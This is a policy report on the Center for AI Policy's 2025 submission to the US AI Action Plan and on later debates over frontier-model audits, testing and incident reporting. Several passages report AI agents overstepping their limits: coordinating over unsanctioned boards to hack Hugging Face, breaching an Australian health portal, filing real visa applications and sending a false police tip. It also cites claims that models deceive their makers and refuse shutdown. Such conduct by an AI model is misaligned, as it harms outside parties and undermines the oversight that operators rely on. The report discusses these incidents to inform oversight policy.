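# The Center for AI Policy's 2025 Submission on the US AI Action Plan

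## The Center for AI Policy, the White House request and the submission

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small advocacy group in Washington that lobbied the US Congress for binding AI safety law from June 2023 until its money ran out in 2025. On 11 March 2025, it responded to a White House request for proposals for a national AI Action Plan. CAIP wanted outside experts to check the most advanced AI models for dangers to national security, and it made five smaller recommendations. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, about two months after CAIP had wound down.

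The Center for AI Policy is distinct from two organisations with similar names, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Center for AI Safety. The Center for AI and Digital Policy sent the White House its own comment. *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan*, a GovTech report on the responses, mentions it separately from the Center for AI Policy.

### A lobby aimed at Congress

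CAIP began with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, according to a 2025 fundraising appeal by its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. The group made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023, lost much of the volunteer team soon afterwards, and reached its full strength of ten only in January 2025, two months before the submission. On average, it had about six full-time people. By Green-Lowe's count, they had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and made 13 administrative filings, a category that includes responses to White House requests.

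The group was a 501(c)(4), named after the section of the US tax code on "social welfare" organisations. A 501(c)(4) may lobby for particular bills without the limits that apply to ordinary charities, and it may endorse candidates, which charities may not do at all. CAIP backed about a dozen bills and two candidates for Congress. But donors to a 501(c)(4) cannot deduct their gifts from taxable income, and many foundations cannot give to one.

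CAIP wanted laws that would make developers less likely to build or release extremely dangerous models. Green-Lowe named three dangers: bioweapons, an "intelligence explosion" (AI improving AI faster than people can follow) and a gradual loss of human power. CAIP had drafted a bill, the Responsible AI Act, centred on compulsory audits. It took the bill to Congress because, in Green-Lowe's view, no other institution could both overrule multi-billion-dollar companies and make decisions that last. A new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI.

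By that reasoning, responding to a White House plan was a poor use of effort, but CAIP probably had several reasons to do it anyway. A comment takes little work, and the group filed them routinely. It also wrote to agencies about the misuse of AI models, federal purchases of AI and the supply chain for drones. The executive branch could do some of what CAIP wanted on its own. For the rest, such as funding export enforcement, CAIP could ask the administration to work with Congress.

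The comments were also useful on Capitol Hill. Green-Lowe wrote that staffers kept asking what some other group thought of a policy. The White House request led hundreds of companies and associations to put their views in writing at the same time, and CAIP was quoting them eleven days after the deadline.

### The request, and what an action plan can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for the AI Action Plan, on 23 January 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its request for information on 6 February and accepted responses until 15 March. OSTP worked through the coordination office of NITRD, a federal programme for computing research, and received 10,068 responses, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*. The White House published the responses on 24 April. The plan followed on 23 July, around the end of the 180 days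 the administration had allowed.

The terms of the request did not favour CAIP, whose main proposal was a new requirement. OSTP was looking for ways to sustain American dominance in AI and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

The plan recommends steps to federal agencies. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that analysed the plan and the comments, described it as an advisory document without the force of law or direct authority even over the government's own actions. The 28-page plan has three "pillars": faster innovation, AI infrastructure built in the United States, and American leadership in international AI diplomacy and security. Three executive orders issued alongside it do bind agencies. They cover "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI technology.

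The plan could not by itself force a developer to open a model to an auditor. That would take a statute or a rule from an agency already authorized to issue one. The plan could at most have recommended CAIP's first request, and IAPP noted that the White House had left out legislative priorities altogether.

### What CAIP asked for

In its executive summary, *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) agreed with the White House that good policy could secure the American lead in AI, but said the country was not on that path because today's AI is "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". According to CAIP, advanced models give wrong answers, deceive their creators and refuse orders to shut down, and they are increasingly able to coach terrorists and criminals through cyberattacks and the design of new bioweapons. CAIP expected AI to direct most of the country's weapons, its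 energy grid and its communications. It warned that even a moderate failure could then cut Americans off from critical infrastructure, and that a total loss of control could kill millions.

CAIP's claims about bioweapons were better supported than its claims about deception and refusal to shut down. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, had told OSTP five days earlier that its newest system showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. It had found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the US and UK government institutes. CAIP's summary gives no example of deception or refusal to shut down, and for its extreme case it quotes a former OpenAI researcher's remark about "a robot rebellion".

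CAIP called third-party national security audits of advanced AI the "number one priority" for the administration's AI policy. It also asked the administration to:

1. recognise frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) as essential infrastructure, so as to gather data on cyber incidents;
2. speed up the National Science Foundation's research on explainability, that is, on why a model produces a given output;
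3. employ more field agents to police the export controls on advanced AI chips;
4. insist that frontier developers take part in planning for emergencies;
5. protect civilians in the United States against drone attack.

The summary does not specify whether a developer could refuse an audit. A day later, the Center for AI Policy clarified in a press release, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), that it wanted audits to be mandatory. Perhaps it had chosen the softer wording for an administration hostile to new rules, since mandatory requirements had been the core of its model bill.

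CAIP did try to limit the burden by asking for a practical definition of frontier AI, so that national security rules would reach only the largest and most dangerous models. It wrote that most AI systems are "relatively benign", especially the smaller ones that start-ups and academics tend to build. Both points appear in an extract from the full response that Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, printed in a comparison of the leading comments.

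### Two other CAIP lists from the same winter

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 21 January, seven weeks before the submission and two days before Trump ordered the government's similarly named plan. CAIP addressed most of its plan to Congress. It asked for whistleblower protection for employees of AI companies, stronger cybersecurity at those companies (including reports of breaches), and safety plans that developers of the most powerful models would have to share with the government.

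The other document, *The Elite Eight*, was published later, on 26 March 2025, and is named after the last eight teams in the American college basketball tournament. In it, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) picked eight proposals that it considered both effective and feasible. Five match requests in the submission. The other three are published risk management frameworks, better security at the leading laboratories, and the preservation of expertise at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. Drone defence, a separate item in the submission, appears only as a scenario for emergency exercises.

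The overlap makes it easy to attribute a request to the wrong document. For instance, CAIP asked Congress for whistleblower protection in January, but this was not among its six requests to the White House in March.

### The other comments, and the question of influence

IAPP counted about 755 comments on the plan from organisations and academics and more than 9,000 from individuals, nearly all of whom were worried about copyright. Some organisations shared the administration's focus on innovation, while others wanted more federal guardrails. CAIP's proposal for audits broadly fits with the second group. The plan included several of the organisations' common requests, among them AI education, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry. It did not include copyright guidance, a federal privacy law or guardrails on high-risk uses.

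The idea of testing AI models for national security risks was popular, though compulsory testing had little support. Anthropic asked the government to build up its own capacity to evaluate models and to keep the AI Safety Institute, which already did this work within the Commerce Department. It accepted that the law should require developers to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks, but said that the government first needed the means to produce that evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, used its *FMF Response* (2025) to support national security testing through programmes of "voluntary" evaluation by government experts.

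The think tanks did not propose mandatory requirements either. The Institute for Progress (2025), which works on innovation policy, wanted the AI Safety Institute to take on a national security mission and report directly to senior decision-makers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), proposed official guidance to help companies encourage independent testing. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, by Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended more government capacity to understand frontier AI and an "agile, pro-innovation approach" to its risks.

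In its list of eight in March, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) cited Anthropic, Google and the Frontier Model Forum as evidence that industry supported the concept of third-party audits. They did support testing, but none of the cited statements endorsed the rule CAIP proposed in the same passage, that every model above some threshold must pass an outside examination before release. CAIP's evidence from Congress matched its proposal more closely. A bipartisan bill from the previous year had proposed a federal process in which technical experts would review advanced models, but it did not pass.

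Other organisations agreed more with CAIP on its smaller requests, especially on chip exports. Anthropic, the Institute for Progress and CNAS all asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, and IAPS wanted a joint federal task force on chip smuggling, led by BIS. The Institute for Progress went further than CAIP on explainability, calling for an effort comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project, while CAIP wanted an existing research programme to move faster.

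IAPS came closest to the infrastructure request by proposing to designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector. It also suggested a council of experts that could meet at short notice over a sudden AI threat, which addresses some of the same concern as CAIP's emergency planning but does not involve drills for developers. Civilian drone defence was the only request for which IAPS, the Institute for Progress and the Frontier Model Forum proposed nothing similar.

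All this makes it hard to credit CAIP with any particular passage of the plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists interpretability (the plan's word for explainability), evaluations and national security assessments among the plan's priorities. CAIP had asked for explainability and for much stronger versions of the other two, but so had larger and better-known organisations. Some of them connected the plan to their own work. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its response to OSTP. An IAPS researcher welcomed the plan's centre for sharing information on AI threats and recalled the institute's earlier work on the subject.

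Overlap of this kind is weak evidence that any one commenter influenced the plan, since so many had asked for the same things. A proposal that only CAIP had made, or a phrase copied from its text, would be stronger evidence. CAIP differed most from these commenters in requesting a compulsory audit, and the plan contained nothing CAIP could cite on that point. IAPP found no guardrails in the plan, and no clear guidance on risk-based regulation beyond some work for NIST. At most, CAIP added some support for requests that were already popular.

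### The end of CAIP

CAIP had largely ceased operating by the time the plan appeared. Green-Lowe had warned in his appeal that the group would have to shut down unless it found more money within 30 days. Around the end of May 2025, Jakub Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of CAIP's newsletter, that CAIP was "shuttering operations due to a lack of funding". He expressed some hope that new donations might revive it.

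The reason the funding stopped is disputed. Green-Lowe blamed the donors, arguing that people who worry about AI safety fund too much research and too little advocacy. Funders did have grounds for caution. A failed research project usually only wastes money, whereas clumsy lobbying can make an issue partisan or help entrench a bad law. Advocacy is also slow to show results. Green-Lowe wanted Congress to have a familiar proposal ready when a disaster or a popular movement finally pushed it to act, and he did not promise a law by any date.

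Others familiar with the funding thought that CAIP's own mistakes mattered more. It had hired too quickly, which left some people in jobs that did not suit them and the group short of technical expertise. Disagreement over strategy contributed to the early departure of two founding members. Green-Lowe's history partly supports this account. He describes heavy turnover in the first year, and until October 2024 he was drafting legislation, managing the staff and writing every grant application himself. He was also asking for money when he criticized the donors, so his judgment of them deserves somewhat less weight. But both explanations could be true, since a funder already nervous about lobbying could see the turnover as a reason to say no.

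## Mandatory national security audits of advanced AI

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a developer's model and safeguards. If a company reports that its new model refuses to help with bioweapons, its own staff will have tested that, but they work for the firm that wants to sell the model. An auditor would repeat the tests, read the company's records and check whether a thief could copy the model and remove the refusals. A government evaluation usually covers less. Officials test what a model can do, often for one kind of danger such as hacking, and need not examine how the company works. An audit can also supply the evidence for a licence, which is legal permission to release the model. Where the law requires no licence, a developer can release the model even if the audit finds serious problems.

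*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that proposes standards for such audits, recommends that auditors assess the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. It also sets out four levels of assurance to clarify what each kind of audit can and cannot establish.

### The scheme CAIP had in mind

In its summary of the submission, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wrote that audits would help security agencies understand the threats and verify the security of leading American technology. The summary left out most of the details, including who would choose the auditors and what would happen if a model failed. Two weeks later, CAIP's list of eight proposals included a requirement that models pass the audit before release.

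The rest comes from CAIP's model law, the Responsible AI Act. CAIP first published it in April 2024 and revised it a year later, seven weeks after the submission. Green-Lowe described the new version as more "Republican-friendly", with more work for private auditors and less for officials. As the Center for AI Policy (2025) explained at its release, the revised law would work like this:

1. It covers developers of general-purpose AI who spend at least $1 billion on training.
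2. Before deploying a model, such a developer needs independent auditors to confirm that its safeguards against a catastrophe are adequate.
3. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, reviews the audit and can demand further safeguards.
4. When satisfied, the office issues a deployment permit.

The office would be small, with special hiring powers to recruit people who can tell a good audit from a bad one. Green-Lowe wrote that it could block a model whenever it found an audit unsatisfactory. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) page uses the phrase "permitting based on independent private audits", which is a form of licensing even if private firms do most of the work. A permit requirement is also stricter than a veto, because an overworked office can delay a release without making a decision.

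CAIP's summary of its March 2025 request to the White House does not mention the office or the permits in the model law. It also includes no spending threshold and no power to stop a release. Attributing the model law's provisions to the submission would therefore overstate what CAIP asked of the administration.

### The argument for compulsion

CAIP's case starts from the claim that advanced AI is unreliable and open to misuse. The submission's summary gave little support for the claim that models disobey, but later events have strengthened it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recounts how hundreds of isolated OpenAI agents used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a large hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Another OpenAI agent broke into the data portal of Australia's public health system. It is unclear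 whether an audit would have prevented either incident. For instance, an auditor who tested the agents one at a time might have missed what they could do together.

CAIP also forecasts that AI will run critical systems. This has not happened on the scale CAIP described, though the government is now helping to bring frontier models closer to such systems. A June 2026 executive order directed officials to make these models available, where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities for cyber defence. CAIP's argument probably doesn't need this forecast, because a terrorist who designs a weapon with a model's help can harm people whether or not AI runs critical systems.

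Green-Lowe argued against relying on developers to be careful, because they are under heavy pressure to release products quickly and a single holdout can undo a voluntary standard that all the others respect. For example, he said OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research and then broken the promise at no financial cost. As a counterexample, Anthropic at first held back a full public release of its Mythos model, according to Gizmodo, and let a limited group of companies and organisations use it to look for security flaws. But Green-Lowe was concerned with the least careful company, and Anthropic's caution places no obligation on its competitors.

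The last premise concerns the auditors. Some developers already hire outside evaluators, but no law requires them to, so the evaluators have to accept whatever access they get. Green-Lowe complained that evaluators mostly see a "preview" model that lacks some abilities of the finished product, and that their work is often rushed or incomplete. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports his point about access, reporting that even the best current assessments do not use non-public information extensively, whereas audits in older industries do. Government testers have sometimes had better access. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* describes developers giving them versions with reduced safeguards so that they could look for dangerous abilities the safeguards might hide.

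Legally requiring audits would not by itself solve the access problem, because a company could still choose the least demanding auditor. Under the Responsible AI Act, auditors have leverage because the federal office can reject an inadequate audit and so keep the model off the market. Without a similar office, the submission's proposal is considerably weaker than the argument for it.

### Objections and replies

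Many in industry and the administration worried that new requirements would slow American companies and help China. Green-Lowe assumed that full testing would take three extra weeks. He argued that this delay would matter only if China were close enough to overtake the United States in three weeks and an AI built without adequate safeguards would still adopt its makers' values. He thought it very unlikely that both were true. If the AI did not adopt those values, it would be dangerous to everyone, including the winner of the race.

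This is a reasonable answer about superintelligence, but many of the advantages at stake are more ordinary, and a company can lose customers in three weeks. CAIP's descriptions of the bill also include no deadline for the federal office, so the delay could be longer. Green-Lowe expected the law to widen the American lead overall by slowing the flow of technology to China. However, he attributed this effect to the bill's security and customer-identification rules for data centres, which could exist without audits.

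The $1 billion threshold would spare small companies, but spending is only a rough guide to danger, and a cheaper model might be just as good at hacking. In its March list, CAIP had proposed a threshold based on capability, which fits the purpose better but is harder to apply because someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it.

Finding competent auditors is a harder practical problem. Green-Lowe admitted that the government had far too few of the right people in-house, which is the reason for the special hiring powers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects legislation to create a market for private auditors that would attract former engineers from the big AI companies and people from the insurance industry. That seems plausible after a few years, but at first a handful of firms would probably do all the audits, and some of their staff might still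 own shares in a company they were auditing.

Conflicts of interest are a problem even with plenty of auditors. If developers choose and pay them, an auditor who fails a model risks losing a client. Green-Lowe's appeal does not discuss who would pay. The office's review is a partial safeguard, but it depends on officials noticing what a friendly auditor left out. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) instead wants government examiners to check developers against binding federal standards, with accredited private verifiers assisting only once there is a market robust enough to "resist capture". This would avoid relying on private auditors at first, but it would require more government experts from the start.

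CAIP tied its audit to deployment. If that means public release, the audit would come late for an intelligence explosion, one of the dangers Green-Lowe cared about most, which would begin inside a company with models it had not yet sold. In a scenario ARI wrote to illustrate its own scheme, the developer notifies resident government examiners 45 days before deploying a model internally.

The final problem is the lack of legal authority to require audits, which CAIP hoped to fix by lobbying Congress. Federal purchasing is a partial substitute, since an agency can decline to buy an untested model, and CAIP supported such testing in a separate letter to the White House budget office. But this approach does not cover companies that do not need the government's business.

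The administration has also acted more forcefully in at least one case. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The briefing does not name the legal basis. The government can therefore sometimes act without an audit law, but developers have little way of knowing beforehand what will trigger such a demand.

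Green-Lowe also faced criticism from the opposite side, by people who wanted a ban on superintelligence research. He agreed that a global moratorium would probably protect people better if anyone could enact and enforce it. In his experience, though, congressional staff responded to that idea with blank stares but invited CAIP back when it talked about audits.

### The plan and the government's own testers

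The plan adopted the idea of testing, recommending that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers. It did not require developers to submit models or give CAISI the power to block them. The plan also called for evaluations of foreign models, as AGORA records.

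CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, a few weeks before the submission, news outlets reported plans for mass layoffs there, which the Center for AI Policy called "an alarming threat" to the country's ability to develop responsible AI. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute and dropped the word "safety". The AI Action Plan gave it this role in July.

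For a while the voluntary approach worked better than CAIP's argument might suggest. The institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). SecureWorld reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

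According to the Congressional Research Service, CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI did publish evaluations of Chinese models, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the unit. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let it publish "to the extent possible", arguing that public results help other researchers and steer businesses away from insecure Chinese models.

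CAISI's independence also came into doubt. By October it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, and that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News, in its version of the AP story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

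These events strengthen the case for auditors outside the government. Private auditors may depend on the companies that pay them, but the White House cannot reassign their staff, even if it wants good news about American AI. The events do not show that CAISI's tests are bad, but outsiders now have few published results to judge the tests by.

### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the administration was reportedly considering a compulsory review of models before release, mainly because of Mythos. The order Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, directs several agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier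 models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies that get early access for defence.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get access, and the public release may come later. The order rules out using its testing section to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. It does not name CAISI, but the Commerce Department takes part through NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

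The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short. In August, Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House had excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from the testing. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, so testing before release arguably matters most for open-weight models.

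The rest of the framework is secret, so it is difficult to say how well it deals with these gaps. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline but would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

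The benchmarks could show attackers what to try, which is a good reason to classify them. That reason applies much less to the general rules, such as how companies enter the scheme or who counts as a trusted partner.

### Audit laws in Illinois and Congress

Compulsory audits have made more progress in legislation. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, which will require large frontier developers there to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. CAIP proposed checking each model before deployment rather than auditing each company annually, but the Illinois audit is also mandatory.

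Two 2026 proposals in Congress would give private auditors a role. Under a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, licensed auditors would review whether companies follow their own safety frameworks and whether their precautions are adequate. The American Action Forum notes that developers would not need government approval before deployment under the draft. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, goes further. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large frontier developers would undergo an annual audit and publish a redacted report. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

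The verifier would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days, and would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer go ahead unless the government found a grave danger, whereas CAIP's Responsible AI Act would make it wait for permission. The FRONTIER Act also addresses auditors' conflict of interest more directly than CAIP's descriptions of its own act do. It would require verifiers to hold a federal license and Congress to receive a yearly report on their independence from the AI industry.

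The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and its drafters had the Illinois law in mind. Green-Lowe had predicted that the federal government might override state AI safety laws, though this bill would replace them with a federal audit. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

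### One model under three schemes

Halden, a hypothetical developer, has spent $2 billion training a general-purpose model that is extremely good at finding flaws in software. Halden's own tests suggest that its safeguards will stop criminals from exploiting this ability, and it wants to release the model next month.

| | Responsible AI Act | The plan of July 2025 | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
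| Who tests it? | Private auditors, whose work a federal office reviews | CAISI, if Halden agrees | Federal agencies, if Halden agrees |
| When? | Before deployment | Whenever Halden and CAISI arrange it | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
| With what access? | Enough to satisfy the federal office | Whatever Halden offers | Access on confidential terms; the detailed rules are secret |
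| Who can stop the release? | The federal office, by withholding a permit | Halden | Halden |
| What does the public learn? | CAIP's summaries promise no public report | Whatever CAISI publishes | Probably very little, since the benchmarks are classified |

If the testers found that a skilled criminal could get past the safeguards and attack water utilities, CAIP's scheme would require Halden to fix the problem or persuade the office that it was not serious. If the auditors missed the problem and a disaster followed, victims with at least $1 billion in combined damage could sue under the bill's liability rules.

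Under the plan, CAISI could warn Halden and other agencies, and Halden would decide what to do. Under the order, the NSA could designate the model as a covered frontier model, and the government and its partners could use their early access to repair vulnerable systems before criminals obtained the model. That head start is useful, but the order gives nobody the power to extend it. Halden might still hesitate to ignore the warning, given what happened to Anthropic.

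If the model had been good at designing pathogens instead, the order's benchmarks would not have tested for that ability, because they measure cyber capabilities. If Halden planned to let anyone download the model, the voluntary framework would exclude it, but the Responsible AI Act would presumably still require an audit because its threshold is based on training costs.

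## Incident reports, transparency, whistleblowers and emergency planning

An audit before release can't warn officials of a later break-in. CAIP also made proposals to keep the government informed about trouble at AI developers and ready to respond. The March 2025 submission called for compulsory emergency planning and reports of cyber incidents. The list of eight proposals that followed it included published safety frameworks, and the January plan for Congress included whistleblower protection.

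### Reporting breaches under CIRCIA

The summary's request to recognise frontier AI as essential infrastructure does not name a law, but in January the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had named the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to amend the act so that AI companies would report under it. An agency cannot amend a statute, so CAIP presumably meant the rule that CISA was writing to implement it.

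CIRCIA requires certain organisations to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left CISA to define the organisations and the incidents. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, describe the definitions that CISA proposed in April 2024. The rule would cover an organisation in any of the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure if it is too big to be a small business or meets criteria specific to its sector. It would have to report an incident that had any one of four effects:

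- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
- a serious effect on safety and resilience;
- a significant disruption of operations;
- a significant compromise of a third party.

The theft of a model would almost certainly meet the first test. It is less clear whether the developer belongs to a critical sector, which is the issue CAIP's request addresses. AI is not one of the 16 sectors, but information technology is, and a large developer might already count as part of it. If so, recognizing AI as a critical sector would mainly have confirmed that the developer was covered.

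CIRCIA also protects those who report. The public cannot obtain the reports under freedom-of-information law, companies keep their legal privilege, and regulators cannot base enforcement on their contents. A developer could therefore be fairly candid about what went wrong.

Businesses have raised serious objections to the proposed rule. At CISA's town halls in June 2026, several speakers expected the broad definition of an incident to bring the agency too many trivial reports. Others worried that CISA would create a tempting target by collecting descriptions of companies' systems and unrepaired weaknesses in one place. CISA asked for better wording but did not commit to changes.

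CISA missed a statutory deadline for the CIRCIA rule in October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), it was still there on 10 November, and only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA in the meantime. The text was not public when the law firm Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October, so outsiders could not tell how it treated AI developers. Even if the administration had granted CAIP's request in full in 2025, no developer would yet have had to file a CIRCIA report.

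### Hacked developers and misbehaving models

CIRCIA collects reports from victims, so a developer can report that spies stole its model. But if a customer uses the model to design a weapon, the developer has nothing to report under CIRCIA because nobody has broken into its systems. *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for NIST and CAISI (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), also separates attacks on AI systems, such as model theft or poisoned training data, from harm caused by misuse or malfunctions.

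In its March list, the Center for AI Policy asked only for reports of breaches by "outside hackers". That requirement would have missed much of what alarmed governments in 2026, when the models themselves did the hacking. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, only after the Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. In the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI was a victim as well as the source, since it said that its models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

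Fischer and Presta conclude that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. Other jurisdictions have gone further, though often with narrow definitions:

| Law | Who reports? | What? | How soon? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Covered infrastructure organisations | Serious cyber incidents they suffer; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours | Final rule under review |
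| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Effective at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force |

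According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout had clearly met the American states' definition by the end of November. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the EU law required a report, since the hack caused no death, damage to critical infrastructure or other listed harm.

The White House began to address the gap in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice page failed to load. The administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers they must disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super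 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

A few days later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that they define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being told to and so compromises the limits its operator set. The definition includes incidents that harm nobody outside the company, but excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the model. The agencies also want reports of near-misses. The definition fits the visa applications well and is closer than CIRCIA to the loss of control that CAIP feared.

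The task force has not said what happens to a developer who doesn't report an incident. On 12 November it was still discussing reporting standards and had adopted no rule, according to a Reuters story relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A rule would also have to deal with slow detection. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company noticed only in late September. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to shorten that delay.

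### Voluntary sharing and the infrastructure label

The plan addressed CAIP's request by proposing an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Several industries already have such centres, where companies warn one another about attacks. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead the new one, with help from CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and share information about threats to AI across the critical sectors. The plan also called for federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies.

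Such a centre could help a hospital find out whether criminals are tampering with a diagnostic system. It would be less useful for CAIP's purpose of counting breaches, because a developer could keep quiet about an embarrassing theft. The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened by December 2026.

In the summer of 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse that uses AI to find and patch software flaws, according to Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises for the programme, called Gold Eagle, were overblown but expected it to help organisations decide what to repair first. Gold Eagle deals with software flaws in general, and a developer would not use it to report a stolen model.

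Voluntary sharing also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they exchange data on threats. The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. If it lapsed, company lawyers would have more reason to advise against sharing. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators have asked for a ten-year renewal.

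In August 2026, the government had still not designated AI as critical infrastructure, and Americans for Responsible Innovation called for it to do so and put CISA in charge. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, a designated industry gets help responding to incidents, security software and threat intelligence, often for free. Any duty to report incidents would still have to come from CIRCIA or another law. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that departments would fight over which of them would lead the new sector. He also pointed to a possible shortcut through ANCHOR-CI, a programme that began in July and lets the director of CISA add individual companies to existing sectors.

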